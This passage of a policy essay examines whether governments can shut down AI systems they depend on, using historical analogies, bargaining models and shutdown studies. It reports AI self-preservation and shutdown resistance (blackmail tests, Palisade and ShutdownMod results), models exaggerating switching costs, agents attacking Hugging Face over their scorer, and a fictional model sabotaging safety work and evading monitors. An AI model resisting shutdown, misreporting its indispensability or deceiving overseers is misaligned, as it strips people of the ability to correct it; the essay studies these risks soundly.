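The military grounded the Osprey within a week even though its substitutes were only partial, probably because it had a routine for doing so. A military aircraft needs a clearance to fly, so the military grounds it by withdrawing the clearance, and everyone involved expects to get it back once certain work is done. CISA had a similar routine for software, with existing legal authority to issue emergency directives and a form for agencies to fill in. The Post Office had no such routine, only a contract with an end date.

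A stop is also easier to agree to when the system is expected to return. NAVAIR had to argue only that the Marines could do without Ospreys until it understood the failed part better, and the Orion directive did not require anyone to decide that the country should live without the system for good. None of the three cases is a permanent shutdown, so none is evidence that a government would permanently give up a system it needs.

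Three cases are too few to separate this many explanations, especially since Horizon ranked worst on every factor. The best evidence that substitutes matter is that Horizon stayed in use even after the harm became visible and the state began paying for it. The best evidence that habit matters is the Osprey case, but it is weaker because eight deaths might have led to the fleet's grounding even without a routine.

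### How far an AI model is like them

CISA stopped every suspect version before working out which ones were safe, and it kept the evidence. A government could do the same with a language model by cutting off its access to networks and data while preserving its weights and logs, so that investigators could find out what it had done.

CISA sorted networks by how much evidence of intrusion each one showed. Those with the most evidence kept Orion off longest, even if they needed it badly. When the Pentagon phased out Claude, it offered exemptions based on need instead.

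A design flaw in an Osprey part may be present in every aircraft that has the part, so it makes sense to ground them all after one crash. Copies of an AI model are even more alike, since they share the same weights. If one copy turns out to have a hidden aim, overseers should assume that the rest have it too. An ordinary helicopter used as a fallback is unlikely to share an Osprey's faults, but a language model used as a fallback for Claude might share some of Claude's if it was trained on similar text by similar methods.

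Horizon shows that a state can remain dependent on a system after it is proven harmful, even when the system does nothing to protect itself. Maven, with its 179 data sources, could become as hard to replace. Horizon did the same work in every branch, so one good successor would be enough. But a general model may draft reports in one office, write code in another and sort intelligence in a third, so each office needs its own fallback. Overseers can, however, stop such a model one office at a time, starting where people can easily take over. The Post Office could hardly have shut down Horizon in stages like this, because branches needed its accounts to keep selling.

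Returning a model to service would be much harder. The National Security Agency knew what malicious code it was looking for in Orion and could confirm that a new version did not contain it. NAVAIR could change how crews inspected and flew the Osprey. No comparable check exists for a model's hidden aims, so even after three months of tests, officials might have to either give the model up or restore it without knowing whether it had any. The more they needed it, the more tempted they would be to restore it. NAVAIR faced a mild version of this problem when it cleared the Osprey without fully understanding the failure, but a model, unlike an aircraft, could behave well during tests in order to be returned to service.

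None of these systems could advise officials on whether to switch it off. Neither the plan to replace Horizon nor CISA's decision to disconnect Orion involved advice from the system itself. Officials deciding the future of a language model may use that same model to draft the business case for replacing it or to assess the risks of disconnecting it.

The spies behind the Orion backdoor had aims, and in that respect they are the closest parallel in these cases to a misaligned model. They had entered CISA's unclassified network, so they might have been able to watch the response to their attack as it happened. According to an inspector general's report covered by Defense Daily, CISA's staff resorted to workarounds that delayed operations and led to lost communications and confusion. A government that suspected a model with access to its email would have the same problem, and would need another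 way to communicate before it began shutting the model down.

Powering down Orion also left the stolen passwords and other points of entry in place. A model with broad access could have created accounts, changed code or passed on data before anyone stopped it. Its overseers would have to search for all of that after the shutdown, and in the Orion case the search took far longer than the shutdown itself.

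## How does dependence become leverage over overseers?

The Post Office's need for Horizon was enough to keep it running, even though the system had no aims. Leverage is influence over overseers that comes from what they would lose without the system. A vendor can use it deliberately, and so could a model with its own aims, but it exists even when nobody intends it.

### Leverage without intent

Overseers who depend heavily on a system need stronger evidence before they switch it off. In the earlier example, the threshold was a 2.3 percent chance that the system is dangerous with a good fallback and a quick replacement, and 16.4 percent with a weak fallback and a slow one. If the overseers initially put that chance at 1 percent, then with the good fallback they should act on a test result that is a little over twice as likely to come from a dangerous system as from a harmless one, while with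 the weak fallback it would have to be about 19 times as likely. An official who has only the weak fallback is therefore following the formula correctly when she does nothing about a result that is five times as likely, even though she may look careless.

She also has less reason to look for evidence. Suppose she puts the chance of danger at 5 percent and the possible harm at 1,000 units. A test would give a worrying result one time in five, raising her estimate to 12 percent. If a shutdown would do 74 units of harm, a worrying result would justify it, since the expected harm of leaving the system on would then be 120 units. The test would reduce the overall expected harm by about 9 units. If a shutdown would do 164 units of harm, she would leave the system on whatever the result, so the test would be worthless as a guide to that decision.

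The test might still help her decide whether to restrict the system's access or start building a fallback. But ordering it would also expose her to blame. If the result is worrying and she leaves the system on, the record will show after an accident that she knew of the risk. Offices may therefore test a system less the more they need it.

Overseers who do act may exempt the offices that depend on the system most. The Pentagon's rules on Claude allowed such exemptions. An exempt office has less reason to find an alternative, so it may well need another exemption later.

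It is hard to tell from outside whether a harmful system stays on because people depend on it, since they leave such systems running for other reasons too. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, either the legal authority or the technical means was missing.

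### When a state needs fewer people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to whole societies. States serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because states need them to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff offices. If a government treats its people too badly, soldiers may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which need taxpayers less and tend to listen to them less. They argue that if AI systems come to do most of the work, citizens everywhere could lose influence in the same way, even if no AI system ever seeks power.

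The same shift can happen inside one ministry. Officers who prepare a target list can insist on another check, and their commander has to take them seriously because he cannot produce the list without them. Once a system prepares the list, their objections matter less and shutting the system down would be more disruptive.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections and oversight boards may survive, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. People may need other AI systems to review those systems' decisions. Overseers would then still have the legal right to order a shutdown but little independent knowledge of whether they should.

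The argument is largely theoretical. Oil states show what happens when a government needs fewer taxpayers, but automating the government itself would change more than that. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption leaves out shutdown, since a government that switched off a system it distrusted would be interrupting that progress. Governments might still leave such a system on because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, those who hold back from using AI fall behind those who do not.

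### What a fallback is worth in a bargain

Leverage can also be used to get concessions. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two sides should divide the gains from a deal. The rule shows how much a fallback is worth to a government, even if the government never uses it.

Suppose a ministry and a vendor can create 100 units of value by working together, and the vendor gets nothing if talks fail. The ministry would then get only what its fallback provides, d. If the ministry's share of the deal is x, it gains x − d by agreeing, and the vendor gains 100 − x. Nash's solution is the value of x that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

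(x − d)(100 − x), which is largest when x = (100 + d)/2.

The ministry gets the value of its fallback, and the two sides split the rest equally. With a fallback worth 80, 20 units are left to split, so the ministry gets 90 and the vendor gets 10. With a fallback worth 10, the ministry gets 55 and the vendor gets 45. The better fallback therefore gains the ministry 35 units, even though it uses neither. The ministry should be willing to pay up to that much for the improvement, plus whatever the fallback would save in a real shutdown.

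The vendor could take its 45 units as money, or as weaker audits, a longer contract or limits on how the ministry may use the product.

Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. No other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. If the two sides' positions are identical, they get identical shares. The outcome stays the same if either side measures its benefits in different units, or if a deal the two sides would not have chosen is ruled out.

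A side can also increase its share by making failed talks worse for the other side. If failure would leave the vendor 30 units worse off, a ministry with the poor fallback would keep 70 instead of 55. Defense Secretary Hegseth's threat to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk can be understood as an attempt to do this. But the rule assumes the two sides reach a deal, and the Pentagon and Anthropic did not. Neither would give way on the two limits on Claude's use, and such limits are harder to divide than money.

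A fallback helps less in another standard model, where the two sides take turns making offers and neither is in a hurry. It helps only when it is worth more than the share its owner would get without it. A ministry with a fallback worth 10 would get an even split of 50, because nobody believes it would walk away from 50 to take 10. With a fallback worth 80, it would get 80. In this model, improving a fallback from 10 to 40 gains the ministry nothing in the talks, though it would still make a shutdown less damaging.

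### The vendor's leverage and the model's

The Pentagon seems to have noticed its weak position in January 2026. After the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Anthropic has called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. On a podcast quoted in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described his alarm that the software might fail or refuse a task during the next such operation. He said that when he told Hegseth, the whole leadership realized how dependent it was on one supplier "without another alternative".

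Relations were already poor. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that in early December Michael was outraged by how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a hypothetical question about a missile attack on the United States. In February, a senior official told Axios that the Pentagon might cut ties with Anthropic but that "there'll have to be an orderly replacement". This was probably true, but by saying it the official also let Anthropic know that the Pentagon could not leave quickly.

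On March 3, days after the break, Michael publicly complained about the AI contracts he had reviewed. He described dozens of restrictions and said that if an operator violated the terms, the model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation", Stone reported for Reuters. Michael did not name the company, but Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems at the time of his review.

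A model could stop working for several reasons. The vendor might cut off access, though Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of doing this to an installed copy of Claude Gov. The vendor might have trained the model to refuse certain tasks, which worried the majority of the D.C. Circuit. Or the model might refuse because of aims that nobody intended it to have. An officer in the middle of an operation would see the same failure in each case. Michael's complaint was about contract terms, so it concerned the vendor's leverage and is not evidence that Claude had any.

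A government can negotiate with a vendor, sue it or hire a competitor. Michael chose competitors, saying he wanted all the leading companies on the same terms "because I need redundancy". But the Pentagon's AI chief said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving the operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

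Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays a report that by late April Google had agreed to adjust its models' safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Looser terms like Google's are roughly what Nash's rule predicts for a buyer whose alternatives have improved. But Google may have been willing to accept them all along, and OpenAI's position shows that more competition did not get the Pentagon everything it wanted.

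A model's leverage would be harder to remove than a vendor's. A government that holds its own copy of the weights is safer if the vendor tries to withdraw the model, but the copy would still have any hidden aims the original has. Hiring a second vendor helps only if its model does not share those aims.

The vendor's commercial interests can also add to the model's leverage. Michael said Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the Pentagon, while its competitors had done less to win large customers by sending engineers to work with them. *Can’t we just unplug it?* observes that companies competing for customers have a clear incentive to make people depend on their systems and to make those systems robust. Neither incentive is sinister, but if the model turned out to be misaligned, that dependence and robustness would help protect it from being shut down.

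### What a system with its own aims would gain

A misaligned model would usually achieve more of its aims if it kept running, so it would have an incentive to stay hard to replace. This does not show that any current model acts on that incentive.

Users could protect an AI system from shutdown by lobbying for it. *Can't we just unplug it?* predicts that people who are fond of the system or worried about its welfare will resist a shutdown as much as people who need it for their work. A misaligned model would therefore benefit from serving influential users especially well. Its overseers could hardly treat this as evidence of misalignment, because a harmless model that served a general well would look the same.

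Users may also be less loyal than this suggests. If Michael is right that Maven's users came to prefer ChatGPT to Claude, users will defend whichever model works best for them, so a misaligned model could keep their support only until a better model arrived.

A model could also affect officials' estimate of the loss from a shutdown. If they ask it which systems and offices rely on it, they are asking a source with a stake in the answer. Suppose a ministry has the good fallback and could replace the model in ten days, with a loss of 23 units. If the model's report gives 180 days instead, the apparent loss rises to 74 units and the threshold for shutdown rises from 2.3 to 7.4 percent. The people who could have caught the error may have left when the model took over their work.

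Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models are impartial when judging whether to replace an AI system. They generated 1,000 scenarios, each comparing the test scores of a deployed system with those of a slightly better candidate to replace it. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. A model that went only by the evidence would give the same advice both times. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model advised keeping the deployed system when it played that system and replacing it when it played the candidate.

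Most of the 23 models had rates above 40 percent, and the full range ran from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4. The biased models often cited switching costs and operational risks that the scenario had not mentioned when they played the deployed system, but dismissed the same costs as negligible when they played the candidate. The bias was strongest when the candidate was only slightly better. Six models were also tested on a version in which the deployed system was a known security risk, and the bias persisted at rates from 31 to 78 percent.

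These models may have been playing the part they were given. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure captures choices, not motives. They also asked models to judge as outsiders, and these models often preferred the old system too when the improvement was small, so some of the caution was reasonable. For a ministry that wants an honest estimate, the motive hardly matters, because a model that exaggerates switching costs to play a role raises the threshold for replacing the old system just as much as one that does so to survive.

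A misaligned model that grades its possible successors has a similar opportunity. It might favor a newer model from its own family if that model was likely to share its aims. Migliarini and colleagues found a preference for same-family successors when they gave models their real names and test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 percent of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 percent, although Claude had the stronger results. The researchers could not tell whether this preference came from what the models had learned about product families or from deliberate training.

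Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, accepted replacement by nearly any competitor, including some with worse results. Its low self-preservation rate may therefore come more from a habit of deferring than from good judgment. A ministry that let it choose its own successor might get a worse system, even though the choice did nothing to keep Claude in use.

Finally, a system could refuse to work, or threaten to, unless its overseers lifted a restriction. In Nash's terms, it would be demanding part of the 45 units that a weak fallback puts at stake. It could not use the money, but it might benefit from more access or less monitoring. To try this, it would need to understand its position and believe that its overseers would give in.

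### How often do present models resist?

In the best-known tests of open resistance, from 2025, Anthropic's researchers placed models in a simulated company where each one could infer from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. According to Perez, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. The rates therefore show what these models did when they had few other ways to achieve their goal, and a model in an ordinary office would usually have more.

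*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a test by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, of whether models would let a shutdown interrupt their work. The researchers gave 13 models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

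Perez reports that most models resisted more often when this instruction appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to take priority over anything a user types. He concludes that a model treats an instruction as one consideration among others, however firmly it is worded.

Thorstad thinks the Palisade results are weak evidence about catastrophic risk. The task involved no serious harm, the results came from a single study, and most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with three leading models and explained exactly how to let the shutdown happen. The resistance disappeared, even when they told the models that the shutdown would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. Models trying to survive should have resisted more when told this, so unclear instructions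 probably explain much of the original result.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, used more ordinary work. It inserted a request to stop at various points in records of agents and developers doing programming tasks, then recorded what a model did next. The study ran 63,000 tests on seven models released in 2026 or still in use then, and let the models check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in sessions recorded from real developers. The table shows the set with the highest rates. Its last column comes from a separate test that planted fake stop requests in files and data the model read.

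| Model | Failed to stop, could check the request | Failed to stop, could not check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

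In the table, much of what looks like resistance seems to be doubt about who is asking. Six of the seven models stopped less often when they could not check the request. Without a check, the models that obeyed most readily were also the easiest to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fake requests. That would be a serious weakness in a system an army relies on, because an enemy could stop it too.

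Doubt about whether the request was genuine does not explain every failure to comply. In the sessions from real developers, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models then gave unfinished work as their reason. In all three sets of tasks, models complied most reliably when told that the team had cancelled the task. These results fit a tendency to finish assigned work better than a drive to survive, although a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behavior.

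Perez adds that nobody knows how often models resist in real use. These experiments also did not measure leverage, because the models controlled nothing their overseers depended on. A shutdown would have interrupted only a programming task or a list of problems. The experiments show that some models sometimes keep working after a request to stop, but not whether a model would exploit an army's dependence on it.

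### Threats and quiet indispensability

No one seems to have reported a case in which a model exploited a state's dependence on it. The most serious known incident involving AI agents in 2026 was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, and some 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research. Perez quotes their August finding that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents. The agents did real damage to the company, but they seem to have been after information about their test rather than their own survival or influence over a government.

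The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Perez repeats the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument that more capable systems might give fewer warnings, because they could better predict which attempts to gain power people would notice. A decline in incidents would then be hard to interpret. This argument makes the lack of known cases weaker evidence of safety, but it isn't a reason to think that something is being hidden.

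An open threat would be a poor strategy for most systems, because it would raise the overseers' estimate of the danger, as a vendor can by refusing an audit without explanation. If a threat to stop work in the middle of an operation raised the estimate from 5 percent to 50, the expected harm would be 500 units. The overseers should then shut the system down at once, whether they would lose 164 units or 344 by doing so. Users who had defended the system would also have a reason to support a shutdown.

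The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports this view, although the vendor held the leverage in that case, rather than the AI system. One executive's question alarmed the Pentagon's leadership, and Anthropic lost much of its leverage once the Pentagon had authorized its competitors. But the military kept using Claude for seven months after the break, and a dangerous system might do harm in less time.

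A threat could still work if the overseers expected more harm from shutting the system down than from leaving it on. In the example, the harm from a shutdown would have to exceed 500 units. No government is known to depend on an AI system that heavily. Even if one did, the overseers would have strong reason to build a fallback in secret, because a system that had made one demand could make another.

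A system that makes no threats avoids all of this. Overseers with the weak fallback will keep it running as long as it does useful work and the estimate stays at 5 percent. A misaligned system does not have to plan this, because offices will come to depend on it for their own reasons.

Dependence on an AI system makes a shutdown less likely, but it does not let the system demand anything in particular, and the protection ends once a good substitute is available. Even so, overseers often give a useful system more access without being asked or threatened. The Pentagon, for example, let Claude onto its classified networks because it expected the model to be useful there.

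## Does a war or a rival state rule out shutdown?

In peacetime, a minister who distrusts her army's targeting system can weigh the danger of keeping it against some lost work. In a war, shutting it down could slow the army, and an enemy who notices may attack before a replacement is running. Evidence of a fault is also most likely to appear in wartime, when the system is most valuable, because staff use it more, in situations that testers never tried and against an enemy who wants to deceive it. The Pentagon was still using Claude in its air campaign against Iran after ordering the model's removal.

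A rivalry can have a similar effect without a war. If a government thinks its best AI system keeps it ahead of another state, shutting that system down looks like disarming first, which few leaders want to do.

In the earlier example with a weak fallback and a six-month gap, suppose a war raises the system's daily value from 1 unit to 3. The loss from a shutdown rises from 164 units to 452, and the threshold rises from 0.164 to 0.452. A government that put the chance of danger at 0.3 should therefore shut the system down in peacetime but keep it running during the war.

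The threshold for shutdown falls again when the war ends. But a rivalry between two large states may last for decades, and a government that waits for it to end before acting on its doubts about the system may never act.

### A committee with a rival two months behind

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turn this argument into a story. Millions of people have read it, including Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a podcast episode about the team's later work. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses 300,000 copies of its model Agent-4 for AI research. Its safety team finds signs that the model is working against the company. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when engineers add random noise to it, which suggests it had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging deception and takeover.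 Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and DeepCent, a Chinese competitor, is only two months behind.

The researchers ask a committee of company leaders and officials to stop using Agent-4 and bring back its predecessor, Agent-3. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would lose America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty in time. The chief executive suggests more safety training and closer monitoring, so that work can continue at almost full speed. OpenBrain and the government had already agreed to have an emergency shutdown system for datacenters, so the committee mostly argues about whether it should stop Agent-4 rather than whether it can.

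The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues and humanity dies out. This ending assumes that Agent-4 is misaligned, that extra training does not fix it, and that it can design a successor that shares its aims. Readers know about the misalignment before the committee votes, so the story shows what a wrong decision might lead to but is little help to a real committee that puts the chance of danger at 20 percent.

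In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. It first cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. Investigators then question copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. Older models take over its work. OpenBrain loses its lead within about two months, but later regains it because the government gives it computing power from other American companies. This raises its share of the world's AI computing to 50 percent, against 10 percent for DeepCent. This ending assumes that conclusive evidence turns up within weeks, that the model does not prevent its own shutdown, and that the United States has a large reserve of computing power. A country without one would take a much greater risk by slowing down.

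Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down is the better choice, but they do not recommend either ending as a plan. AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), revisits the assumption that OpenBrain can simply shut Agent-4 down. It also gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each one month behind. They would put more pressure on OpenBrain to keep going, but if the government stopped Agent-4, it could switch to a competitor's model, provided it trusted that model.

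### Smaller gaps and greater dangers

A shutdown can take away only part of what the system does for an army. Suppose one function provides a quarter of the system's wartime value and half of the possible harm. Suspending only that function would cause a loss of 128 units, even if the loss from switching stayed at 20. The threshold for suspending it would be 0.256, compared with 0.452 for the whole system. OpenBrain would also have lost only part of its capability, because it could have fallen back on Agent-3. Agent-3 had sped up American research about 25 times, while DeepCent's models sped up Chinese research about 10 times, so Agent-3 was at first still better than DeepCent's best system.

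A government may also be able to hide the gap. Suppose two of the three units of daily value come from stopping a rival that would otherwise exploit the system's absence. If the rival does not notice for the first 60 days, the loss falls from 452 units to 356. Secrecy helps more before a war than during one, because an army that is already fighting needs its target lists even if the enemy doesn't know they are late. Announcing the removal publicly, as President Trump did online with Claude, also makes the gap hard to hide.

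A government could also limit the loss by slowing its rival down, but MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay an AI project, since developers can restart from a saved copy. In the tabletop exercises it describes, players often had the United States and China sabotage each other's projects, and development continued on both sides. A state that believes its survival depends on advanced AI may accept such delays and keep developing it.

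The rivalry argument is weakest where it treats the suspect system only as a weapon, because a misaligned model with access to war plans could misdirect strikes or help the enemy. In *AI 2027*, the intelligence agencies worry most that a rogue AI will escape and ally with a foreign adversary. If a war triples both the possible harm and the daily value, the threshold for the weak fallback and long gap is 0.151, slightly lower than in peacetime.

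| Fallback share (q) | Days to replacement (T) | Peacetime threshold | War triples value | War triples value and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 180 | 0.164 | 0.452 | 0.151 |
| 0.7 | 180 | 0.074 | 0.182 | 0.061 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.015 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.010 |

A war favors keeping a suspect system if it raises the system's value more than the harm the system could do. That is probably the case for software that marks trucks in drone video, but a war may well raise the potential harm more for a model that reads secret plans and writes code for military networks. The last row shows that war makes little difference to a government with a good fallback and a quick replacement.

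In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race to advanced AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, sees less conflict between these goals and treats resilience and risk management as part of competing.

A rival that keeps its own system running may face the same danger, since it cannot rule out hidden aims either if it trained its model by similar methods. Even if it has doubts, it may not stop. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned but sees no way to slow down without falling further behind, and it adopts a safety method mainly because it hopes the method will work. The rival's danger is only partly an advantage for the government that stopped, because a failure of the rival's system could also harm other countries.

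### Stopping together

Two rivals who distrust their own AI systems may both be better off if both shut them down. Suppose each thinks its system has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, so that leaving it on means an expected harm of 200 units. If both stop, neither can exploit the other's shutdown, and each loses only the same 164 units as in peacetime. If one stops alone, it loses 452. Both would rather stop together than keep their systems running, but neither wants to stop first.

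The strength of the agreement the two sides need depends on how much either could gain by cheating. A side that secretly kept its system on would still face the expected harm of 200 units, minus whatever it gained from the gap left by the other's shutdown. If that gain is less than 36 units, each side would rather stop if the other does, so each only needs to be confident that the other will. If the gain is larger, both are tempted to cheat, and they need inspections or penalties.

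The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. On September 25, 2026, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement gave no start date for the channel and left open which incidents would qualify and what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

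In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the broadcaster Voice of America, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. He says both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

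Two months later, the channel still seems to be only a plan. In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). There seem to be no reports that it had opened by late November. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

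Human involvement would not by itself make a shutdown easier. An officer who approves every target on a list may still need the system to produce the list. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

The channel could still be useful in a crisis. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would now convince the other that a break-in by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which people playing the president's national security advisers faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the exercise, finding out who was responsible was key to shaping the international response. The channel might help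 with that, but neither government has promised to shut anything down. A government that used it to announce a shutdown would also reveal the gap to its rival.

More ambitious proposals mostly aim to stop or slow the development of new models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a similar call for the United States and China to carry out a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Such a deal would not in itself remove a suspect model from an army, but it would make an older model a better fallback, because the rival's models would improve more slowly or not at all.

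Inspectors could probably check whether a large datacenter was running. But an army might have to let a rival inspect its classified networks to prove that it had removed a model from its targeting system. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Training runs and product releases

AI companies also have rivals, yet OpenAI halted some of its work in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

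OpenAI gave up some progress and future revenue, but its customers could keep using the models they already had, and no office had yet organized its work around GPT-6.1 Astra. If a new model would provide 0.5 units more benefit a day than the old one, a two-week delay loses 7 units, with no added loss from switching systems. If two weeks were enough to find and fix a fault that could do 1,000 units of harm, the delay would be worthwhile whenever the chance of that harm was above 0.7 percent. A company can also make this decision by itself, whereas an army has to consider troops who are already using the system and an enemy who may take advantage of its absence.

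A developer can lose this freedom if it relies on a model before releasing it. In *AI 2027*, the dispute is over OpenBrain's internal use of Agent-4, which already runs much of the company's research and handles its cybersecurity.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also began working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A false alarm that triggered such a procedure would waste some computing time in a training run, but it could stop a targeting system in the middle of a battle.

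### When waiting leaves only last resorts

A government that keeps using a suspect AI system through a war may get better evidence about the system, but it may also lose the ability to act on that evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a scale of warning levels. At level 2, deployed AI systems show isolated problems. By level 4, incidents are widespread and have caused measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few ways to contain the harm remain.

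*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, examines three options with global reach that the United States could use on its own. It assumes that a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and is an imminent threat to the government and to human life. The study leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a datacenter.

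The most destructive option would be to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulses damage the electronics the AI runs on. The pulses could also cripple power grids, telecommunications and the computers people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer considers the effect on the AI highly uncertain, so the country might suffer all this damage without stopping it.

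Shutting down the global internet would disrupt essential services and the world economy. The shutdown would probably be incomplete, because the internet has many alternative routes. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to find and remove the remaining copies without using the internet to coordinate.

The third option is to release specialized AI programs that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or find and delete it. Vermeer thinks this would do less damage and be more likely to work, but such programs are still speculative. A program capable enough to defeat the rogue AI might also escape human control.

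Vermeer concludes that governments cannot count on any of these options, so prevention and planning with other countries before a crisis are essential. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also recommend preparing emergency procedures. Either of the first two options might disable an army's other computers and communications, along with any fallback that depended on them. A government that had kept a suspect targeting system to avoid a six-month gap could therefore lose much more by using one of these options.

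## Which designs keep a fallback ready?

Whether a government can bear the loss from shutting down a suspect AI system depends mostly on what takes over the work. The formula for that loss, (1 − q)vT + c, assumes the fallback supplies its share q as soon as the system stops. Few real fallbacks start that quickly, so planners need two more standards.

The minimum acceptable service is the least work, at a stated quality, with which an office can still do its duty. For a supply staff this might be every urgent request answered within a day, with no more errors than usual. The recovery time, R, is the time from the shutdown order until the fallback reaches that level. If the office gets nothing done before then, the loss is

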